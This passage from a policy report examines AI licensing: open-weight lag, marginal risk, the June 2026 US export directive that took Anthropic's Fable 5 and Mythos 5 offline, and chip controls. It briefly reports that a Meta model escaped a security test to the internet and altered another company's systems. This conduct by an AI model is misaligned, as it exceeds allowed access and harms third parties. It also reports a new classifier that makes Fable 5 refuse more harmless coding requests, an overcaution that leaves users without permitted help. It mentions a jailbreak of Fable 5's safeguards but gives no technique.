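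The sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The comparison of 17 benchmarks shows it growing since January 2025, while AISI found it shrinking for hacking. Both could be true, because developers improve some skills faster than others. Legislators should probably plan for a gap of anywhere from four to eight months.

### How long a licence delays public access

The following calculation is this report's own simple model and does not come from a published source. Suppose a covered developer would release a closed model on some date, and a licence holds it back for R months. An open-weight equivalent arrives L months after the original date, whatever the authority does. The public first gets the capability from whichever model comes out sooner, so the licence delays access by

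min(R, L)

months. With a lag of four months, a two-month review delays the capability by two months. A twelve-month hold delays it by only four. For the other eight months, the authority keeps the covered model off the market while anyone can download an equivalent. If the lag were eight months, the same hold would gain eight. A permanent refusal gains exactly L, which is the gap between the two dates (U − C) in the earlier formula.

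Like the earlier formula, this one counts first access of any kind. Here the weights become downloadable in month 4 with or without a licence, so the licence delays only the closed service. If the hold is longer than the lag, the public first gets the capability as downloadable weights, without the developer's controls.

If followers can get the capability only by distilling the released model, the lag starts at release and downloadable weights arrive after R + L months. With a twelve-month hold and a four-month lag, that is month 16.

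The case between these extremes assumes, for illustration, that followers need four months with access to the released model and nine without it. The table shows results for all three cases, counted in months from when the covered developer would have released the model.

| What followers need | Hold (R) | Public first gets the capability | Weights become downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months, with or without the released model | 2 months | Month 2 | Month 4 |
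| Four months, with or without the released model | 12 months | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Four months, starting only at release | 2 months | Month 2 | Month 6 |
| Four months, starting only at release | 12 months | Month 12 | Month 16 |
| Four months from release, or nine alone | 2 months | Month 2 | Month 6 |
| Four months from release, or nine alone | 12 months | Month 9 | Month 9 |

In the last case, a hold longer than nine months gains nothing more. The time outsiders need to match the model on their own therefore limits what a national licence can achieve, and the published estimates do not measure that time.

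### Marginal risk

Once an equivalent model can be downloaded, refusing a licence to another one prevents little harm. Policy writers describe this in terms of marginal risk, which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied to open models in 2024. A model's marginal risk is the extra harm its release makes possible, compared with what people can already do using existing models, search engines and other tools. A very dangerous model might have almost no marginal risk if criminals already have something as good.

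The United States and its intelligence-sharing allies jointly warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that governments could no longer confine AI hacking abilities to well-meaning users. That conclusion was premature, at least for the most advanced skills. In CAISI's July test, Mythos Preview earned well over twice as many ExploitBench points as GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, so withholding Mythos Preview still kept some abilities from attackers. GLM-5.3 reduced that benefit later in the summer. The marginal risk of releasing a withheld model falls as open-weight models approach its abilities, so an authority would have to repeat the comparison over time.

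The comparison between downloadable and withheld models also has to cover the right abilities. In July hacking tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. But on ExploitBench it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. An authority that looked only at whether a model could complete the simulated attack might conclude that a leading closed model had no hacking abilities beyond Kimi K3's.

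Safeguards also complicate the baseline. UK AISI and CAISI point out that several models can now complete the simulated attack, and four publicly released closed models had already done so. This does not show that publishing Kimi K3's weights added little risk, because the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and customers get those models with the safeguards on. For a criminal, the realistic baseline is a closed service that may refuse the request or suspend the account. Publishing weights can therefore add substantial marginal risk even when closed models are equally capable, while a closed service that matches weights already in circulation adds much less. A lower price can also add risk. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost one seventieth as much to run as Opus 4.5 on AISI's network, and a model that much cheaper lets an attacker try many more targets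 for the same money, even if it is no more capable than its predecessors.

Marginal risk can also mislead an authority that handles one application at a time. Each model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so the authority approves it, and the approved model becomes the baseline for the next. After ten such approvals, the total increase in risk may be more than the authority would have approved in a single step. Foreign releases also raise the baseline, without any application.

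### Would the lag persist if the leaders slowed down?

The measurements come from a period when American developers kept releasing strong models, which a strict licence would change. If followers make any use of those releases, losing them would slow followers down. A measured lag of four months therefore implies a lag of at least four months for a withheld model. The main exception is a licence that drives researchers or companies abroad.

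Some evidence suggests that followers depend on the leaders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the model's weak hacking scores as support for the American accusation that Moonshot distilled a Claude model. A model distilled from Claude would presumably learn least where Claude refuses to answer. But a model built with less computing power and no access to American models might also do worst on the hardest tasks, so the scores fit both explanations.

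The Mythos Preview case suggests that followers can make substantial progress without the withheld model itself. Anthropic never put it on general sale, yet within about four months Zhipu had a model that could build complete exploits. The case does not isolate the effect of withholding, because OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counted both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Anthropic also accuses Zhipu of copying from its other models. A licence that held back only one company's model would leave followers with similar alternatives.

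A release licence and a training licence would affect the lag differently. Under a release licence, the leaders could keep improving their models in private, so public indexes would show open-weight models catching up even if the true gap were growing. Epoch AI already warns that its estimate of the lag may be too low because closed developers do not always release their best models. Under a training licence, the leaders would slow down. If they stopped for a year while outsiders kept their present pace, outsiders would erase a four-month lead in four months and then move ahead. From then on, holding the leaders back would no longer delay the arrival of more capable models. Outsiders might not keep that pace, however, because they have much less computing power and would no longer have new American models to learn from.

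## What happened when Washington required a licence for two models in June 2026?

Lags of four to eight months matter to a government only if it can hold a model back. In June 2026 the US government held models back twice within two weeks. It required a licence for two Anthropic models, which stayed offline for about 18 days, and it persuaded OpenAI to limit a new model to chosen customers for 13 days. Neither action relied on a law written for AI.

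### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", with the director of the National Security Agency making the decision. In the same 60 days, they had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company that joined could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

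Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (12 June 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, secured this limit to avoid what he regards as "regulatory capture", in which big companies turn regulation to their own advantage.

The disclaimer applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves any authority a department already has by law. The Commerce Department already had the power to require export licences.

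The voluntary part also had weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software.

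Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Freifeld, who saw a copy of the letter, reported for Reuters that Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that the department was treating access to a model as an export,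 a new legal theory that an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada soon challenged in court.

The licence requirement applied only to foreigners, so American citizens could legally have kept using both models. But the letter took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a customer's nationality in real time. That night it disabled both models for everyone worldwide, including the Glasswing defenders. Older Claude models stayed on sale.

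The reason for the letter is partly disputed. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, or "jailbreak", and the government learned of their report. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. It later tested the technique on other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, identified the same software flaws. The Amazon researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce that code, including the small Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

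This argument from marginal risk looks strong for the reported technique, although Anthropic ran the tests itself. It does not settle what a better jailbreak might have unlocked. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

An unnamed administration official gave Axios a different account, saying that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks. An anonymous person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its deployment. Both accounts could be accurate if the request to pause came after the launch, or if different offices were talking to the company.

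Anthropic pursued a fix for the jailbreak, but the official's reason implies that the remedy is to harden the government's computers, which only the government can do.

### Why access returned, and on what terms

Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June he wrote again, exempting Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but keeping the restriction on Fable 5. Axios, which saw the letter, reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that he cited "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

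Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the fullest first-hand account of what had changed. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier stops that technique in more than 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and passes them to the older Opus 4.8. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. Techopedia credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post presents it as the company's own.

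Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to political terms that went further than the technical fix. It would look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) takes these terms from a letter that Reuters saw, and adds that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic says it also promised officials early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power for joint research.

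Nobody published a test that Fable 5 had failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June. Officials had told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once it addressed their security concerns, according to unnamed sources in Fortune (2026). Lutnick's announcement referred to the risk of diversion "now presented" by the models, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes had persuaded him. The wish to harden government systems first may also have played a part, since the June order had given agencies until 2 July to start on their own defences. The documents show that a fix and a set of promises came before the withdrawal, but not which of these was necessary.

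### GPT-5.6: a request in place of a licence

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers instead of the public. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown officials the models' capabilities before the launch, and they had asked it to start with trusted partners whose participation it shared with the officials. OpenAI expected a general release within weeks. It said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

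During the preview, the government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web (2026). Techopedia writes that Lutnick reportedly phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. If he did, the word "request" understates the government's pressure.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. Yet a week earlier Lutnick had written publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT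 Work tool* (2026) reported Altman as saying the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration.

The White House official was probably right about the law. No known rule stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June, so the preview was not strictly an approval gate. But OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department take a competitor's models off the market. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, argues that directives backed by criminal penalties make the voluntary framework coercive in practice. That seems to fit these two weeks. If OpenAI would otherwise have opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, waiting for permission that was not officially required delayed public access by 13 days.

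### Did users move to Chinese models?

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic in the early morning of 13 June, Beijing time. A model of about 750 billion parameters cannot be trained in a day, so the directive did not prompt Zhipu to build GLM-5.2, though it may have affected how Zhipu sold it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* quotes the company's founder lamenting on X the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models".

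The most frequently quoted evidence is Zhipu's share price. On Monday 15 June the shares rose by as much as 48%, to HK$1,620, and closed up 32.8% at HK$1,457, according to Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026). Chang reported the same peak in the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. The two percentage gains are consistent, since both imply a close of about HK$1,100 the Friday before.

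The rise is therefore well established, but its cause is not. Investors learned of the shutdown and of GLM-5.2 over the same weekend, so one day's trading cannot separate their effects. The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026) reported that JPMorgan and Bank of America had also raised their bets on the company because they expected cheap Chinese models to gain from the restriction. Other reports pointed to causes unrelated to Anthropic. RTHK (2026), the Hong Kong broadcaster, linked the surge in investor interest to GLM-5.2's benchmark scores, which narrowly trailed those of the leading closed models. Semafor's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu plans billion-dollar share sale amid rally* (2026) reported a rise of around 2,000% since the company's January flotation, and attributed the wider rally in Chinese AI shares to Beijing's efforts to spread the use of AI and ease listing requirements.

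A share price reflects what investors expect users to do. Zhipu's subscriptions and traffic before 12 June, during the shutdown and after 1 July would be better evidence of whether users switched, ideally broken down by country. R Street's essay, which makes the strongest claims about substitution, includes no such figures.

There is some reason to doubt that many Fable 5 customers switched to GLM-5.2 in those 18 days. Claude Opus 4.8 remained available, and the newsletter item *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* ranks GLM-5.2 second to it on three benchmarks of long coding tasks. Customers who wanted quality could therefore move to Opus 4.8 and stay with Anthropic. Those who wanted a low price already had a reason to leave, because Zhipu's subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. The directive added a worry about reliability, but customers may not act on it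 until they next choose a supplier. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, saw an opening for cheaper Chinese models within four days, but that does not show that Anthropic had lost customers to them.

### Did the directive contain anything?

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, concluded that the shutdown helped Chinese developers and that restricting a particular model does not contain a capability. For the second claim, it cites what happened after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, obtained comparable results by running several older open-weight models in parallel on the same code. The Japanese developer Sakana AI also reported that its system Fugu matched Mythos and Fable.

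R Street concludes more from these examples than they show. The two firms worked on code that Mythos Preview had already searched, which may have made the flaws easier to find, and Sakana was describing its own product. Finding flaws is also only part of the ability at issue. In CAISI's July test, GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview at writing working exploits, so the most advanced skills were probably not yet available in downloadable models at the time of the directive.

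Yet the directive may have prevented very little harm, for a reason R Street does not give. Fable 5's safeguards already kept those hacking skills from the public, so the shutdown protected anyone only if an attacker would otherwise have found a serious jailbreak between 12 June and 1 July. Anthropic knew of no method that unlocked all kinds of hacking help. The harm to defenders is more certain, since those using Mythos 5 lost it for at least two weeks.

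*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that allied users can lose a leading model overnight if Washington wishes. It contrasts the June order, whose threshold is classified, with the European Union's AI Office, whose powers to demand information and evaluate models come from a published statute. RUSI expects other countries to rely more on open weights and on models of their own. Some of its examples cannot be effects of the directive, such as Latin America's Latam-GPT, which dates from February. But some European lawmakers called the shutdown a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

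One letter stopped two commercial models within hours, which is the best evidence in the episode against critics who call AI licences unenforceable. The letter worked because Anthropic is an American company and kept the weights on machines it controlled or could cut off. Neither condition held for GLM-5.2 once Zhipu had published its weights.

### What carries over to a planned licensing system

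Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what criteria he would use to lift the requirement or grant a licence, how long a decision would take, and who would make it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether open-weight models already had the capability that worried him. A licensing statute would normally settle the first three points before anyone applied, so the confusion of June is weak evidence against licensing as such. Anthropic made a similar distinction on the night of the shutdown, when it supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a process "grounded in technical facts" but objected that the June process was not.

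The episode shows that a licence condition based on customers' nationality becomes a ban if the developer cannot check nationality, so a statute would have to require those checks well before it enforced the condition. It also suggests that government testers can examine a model or a new safeguard in two or three weeks when it is their most urgent task, though it does not show whether they could keep that pace with a dozen applications waiting.

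The episode provides little evidence about leakage. The hold lasted eighteen days, far less than any measured lag, so open-weight developers had no time to catch up with Fable 5 and companies had no time to move abroad. The episode also did not test delay before release, because the public had already had Fable 5 for three days.

A planned licensing system could be better or worse for customers than the June requirement. That requirement covered one company, so customers could turn to OpenAI or to Anthropic's older models. A system that covered every leading American developer might push more customers towards foreign weights. But a system with known deadlines would hold back a model before customers came to depend on it, so they would not suddenly lose it on a Friday night.

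The administration's quarrel with Anthropic makes the case even harder to generalise from, because officials might have handled the same flaw in a rival's model informally. Earlier in the year the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted speculation that officials were singling the company out, and argued that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat and whether other models posed it too.

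The first of Lutnick's later letters exempted certain users from the licence requirement, and the second withdrew it altogether. Neither granted Anthropic a licence, so the episode provides no public example of officials weighing an application, refusing one or defending a refusal in court.

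## Can national law reach foreign developers, published weights and firms that move?

Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic was an American company and still held the weights. Where either condition is missing, a government needs another means of enforcement. It might target the websites and machines that carry a published model, a foreign company's sales and supplies, or whatever a departing company can't easily take with it.

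### Published weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, requires licences for sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad. Its regulations exempt anything publicly available that can be passed on without restriction, which includes openly released weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review blog essay, links the exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. A company could therefore need a licence to send a file of weights to one foreign customer but not to post the same file publicly.

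Congress could pass a law against certain releases, but the First Amendment would still apply. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends free-speech protections in any licensing regime either way. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that block publication in advance, as a licence requirement for releasing open weights would.

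The US government has written one export control specifically for model weights, entry 4E091 on its list of controlled items. The outgoing Biden administration added it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with chips. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the entry covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume refusal for all but 18 friendly countries and territories. The control also covered weights made outside the United States if they came from a facility built around controlled American chips. On paper, a company in Abu Dhabi that trained a large closed model on Nvidia hardware would have needed US permission to send the weights to Cairo.

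But the entry did not cover published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS's judgement that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". Chinese developers were publishing many of their best models, and outside estimates put the training compute for all of them below 10^26 operations, so the control would probably not have applied to any of them.

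It never took practical effect either. Most duties were due to start on 15 May 2025, and two days earlier BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that BIS did this with a press release and an instruction not to enforce, and left the text in the regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS did not delete the entry and its extension to foreign-made weights until 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, so the control stood unenforced in the regulations for 22 months.

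### Is using a hosted model an export?

In June Commerce relied on the theory that letting a foreigner use a closed model is an export, even if the weights never leave the company's machines. For foreigners inside the United States, the letter to Anthropic relied on "deemed exports", under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as sending it to that person's home country. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted new technologies from this treatment because of the burden on American business.

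The Harvard essay casts doubt on the theory. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, but a Fable user receives answers to questions without seeing the weights, architecture or code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release. It also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

Commerce could reply that access gives away much of the technology because it allows distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations expressly exclude that version from deemed exports. The comparison is less convincing if Anthropic's accusations are true, because copying through more than 100 million exchanges would then be an established practice. Even then, distillation would justify controls on bulk users, but Lutnick's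 letter applied equally to a Canadian lawyer asking about a contract and a rival developer.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another basis, that individual answers might be controlled technology. Just Security gives the example of someone in a restricted country trying to get code for a missile guidance system. Controlling such answers would be narrower and easier to defend, but Lutnick's letter named two models and didn't specify any kind of answer. Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June and argued, among other things, that the models and their outputs are informational materials. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

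Export law therefore gives the US government clear authority only over private transfers of unpublished weights to people abroad. A licence requirement for releasing closed services or open weights would be legally much more secure if Congress created it.

### Reviewing open releases, and what remains afterwards

A government that wants to stop an American company's open release has to act before the upload. But according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the voluntary testing programme that followed the June executive order apparently leaves out open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. His main example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish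 the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less strictly.

The usual objection to testing an open model's safeguards is that users can remove them in minutes, which makes the test pointless. A strong answer is that testers should remove the safeguards themselves, measure what the model can do without them, and base the decision on that result, so that the review covers the model criminals will actually have. MacCarthy answers instead that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning or distillation. That answer is weaker because the owner of a closed service can detect such customers and cut them off.

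Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The size of the best models creates one such chokepoint. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, while a gaming graphics card holds a few dozen gigabytes at most. Most people who want to use the model must therefore rent a server or pay a company to run it.

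MacCarthy names Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that an American ban on hosting dangerous models could bind. He compares such a ban to laws against copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which governments keep although some people break them. He goes too far in claiming that bad actors would have to use these services, because Alibaba runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope, and companies in many countries rent out servers. He accepts that offshore facilities leave a gap and hopes cooperation with China will close it. Without that cooperation, a hosting ban would cut ordinary American businesses off from a dangerous model and make it harder for amateurs to find. It would do little against a foreign intelligence service or models small enough to run at home.

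### Foreign developers and access to the market

A state can't order a company in Beijing to apply for a training licence, but it can set conditions for selling to its own residents. The EU AI Act does this for general-purpose models, wherever the developer has its headquarters. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so it covers the largest Chinese models, which an American threshold of 10^26 would miss. Developers don't need approval before releasing these models, but the Commission can intervene afterwards.

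Those powers work best against a company with European revenue to lose. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek-R1. The Commission has partly addressed such evasion. Under its July 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes responsible as the model's provider. The law then applies to a business the Commission can find, though that business may know little about how the model was trained.

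Americans use Chinese models enough to give Washington some leverage. National Law Review reports that Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models. But open-weight developers earn nothing directly when an American company runs their models on its own servers. Exclusion from the American market would therefore cost them less than it would cost a company that sells access to a closed model, and American users would bear much of the loss.

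Washington has so far taken few direct measures against Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of Axios' reporting, describes several that officials discussed but did not adopt. One was an executive order that would make American companies guarantee the security of Chinese models they host and accept liability if someone compromised them. Commerce officials also circulated draft rules that would use supply-chain security powers against Chinese open models, but other officials objected to their effect on innovation. By July the administration reportedly preferred gradual pressure through procurement rules and security warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare,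 a site on law and national security.

The main measure in use is the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to a listed organisation. It does not ban the organisation's technology, and the ChinaTechNews article is misleading when it describes a listing as blocking American access to that technology. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025. Seventeen months later Zhipu published GLM-5.2, and Americans could legally download it. A listing can make it harder for a developer to buy chips, and it creates risks for Americans who send technical data to the developer's own service, but it doesn't keep the model out of the country.

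Sanctions would raise the free-expression problem again. The emergency-powers law that presidents use for sanctions does not let them block informational materials, and federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they stopped President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Congress later passed a statute that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying the app while it remained under Chinese control, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Legislators could place a similar restriction on companies that host models. But the justices relied heavily on the data TikTok collected about Americans, and a model running on an American server sends no data to its developer. The president also postponed enforcement of the TikTok law several times, so even a valid statute may go unenforced.

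| Measure | Status for Chinese models and developers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU power to restrict or recall a model | In force since August 2026 | Existing copies; developers with nothing to lose in Europe |
| Privacy orders | Used by Italy against DeepSeek's chatbot in 2025 | Downloaded weights |
| Bans on government devices | Used against DeepSeek in 2025 by Australia, Texas and New York, among others | All private use |
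| Entity List | Used against Zhipu; considered for Moonshot | Americans' use of published weights |
| Liability for American hosts | Considered | Foreign hosts and private machines |
| Supply-chain rules against open models | Drafted, not adopted | Not settled, since no rule was issued |
| Sanctions | Considered | Possibly all published weights, if they are informational materials |

### Reaching a developer through its chips

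Washington has much more power over the hardware that foreign developers use. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and in November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to chips bought anywhere for companies headquartered in China. Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as data centres there supplied computing power to China. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled onward.

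BIS dealt with ownership first, confirming on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). It then dealt with renting, in a rule that it made public on 16 November and put into force three days later. The rule required a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, count in the same way.

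The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. National Law Review works this out as about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A rough calculation shows what a developer could do just under the limit. In 16-bit arithmetic it equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. If training used 40% of that capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total would be

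7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

That is more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and about a ninth of the largest known Chinese training run, which would take over two years at this rate. So the limit obstructs new flagship models, but it does almost nothing to stop a company from refining an existing model on answers it has already collected. The distillation example given earlier needed about 8 × 10^20 operations, which would take under an hour.

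BIS tried to close off ways around the rule. It counts data centres that share work as a single system, so splitting a large training run between neighbouring buildings doesn't avoid the requirement. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the requirement also covers a customer outside China that trains models for someone in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip already installed abroad can need a licence if the data centre starts using it for a prohibited customer. Sellers must check their customers' customers, including who owns them, and BIS presumes that a seller knows of a violation if the data centre won't provide the information. The ownership checks are meant to catch companies that restructure or create spin-offs to escape the rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit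 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling. Commerce has warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

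The remaining gaps are partly legal. The rule doesn't cover chips in the United States, which nobody has exported, so it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting computing power there. BIS's authority is also in doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to say that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. Commerce has a better argument here than it had against Anthropic, because the licence attaches to chips, which are physical goods that somebody ships or transfers. Its argument is weaker when it suggests that many older rental deals were already illegal, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote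 Access* (2026) calls contestable.

Political will is another uncertainty. Before the rule, the Treasury, State and War departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, on the Entity List. Bessent told CNBC, in remarks reported by VOA, that Commerce controlled the decision and had not listed the company. Trump said there were "two different views" and that both were acceptable. In January his administration had relaxed its policy on some chips for China by moving them to case-by-case review. One condition, according to National Law Review, is that cloud companies promise not to transfer model weights trained on those chips. This is a rare American attempt to control foreign weights before they are published, and its value depends on whether officials can trace where the weights go.

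### Firms that move

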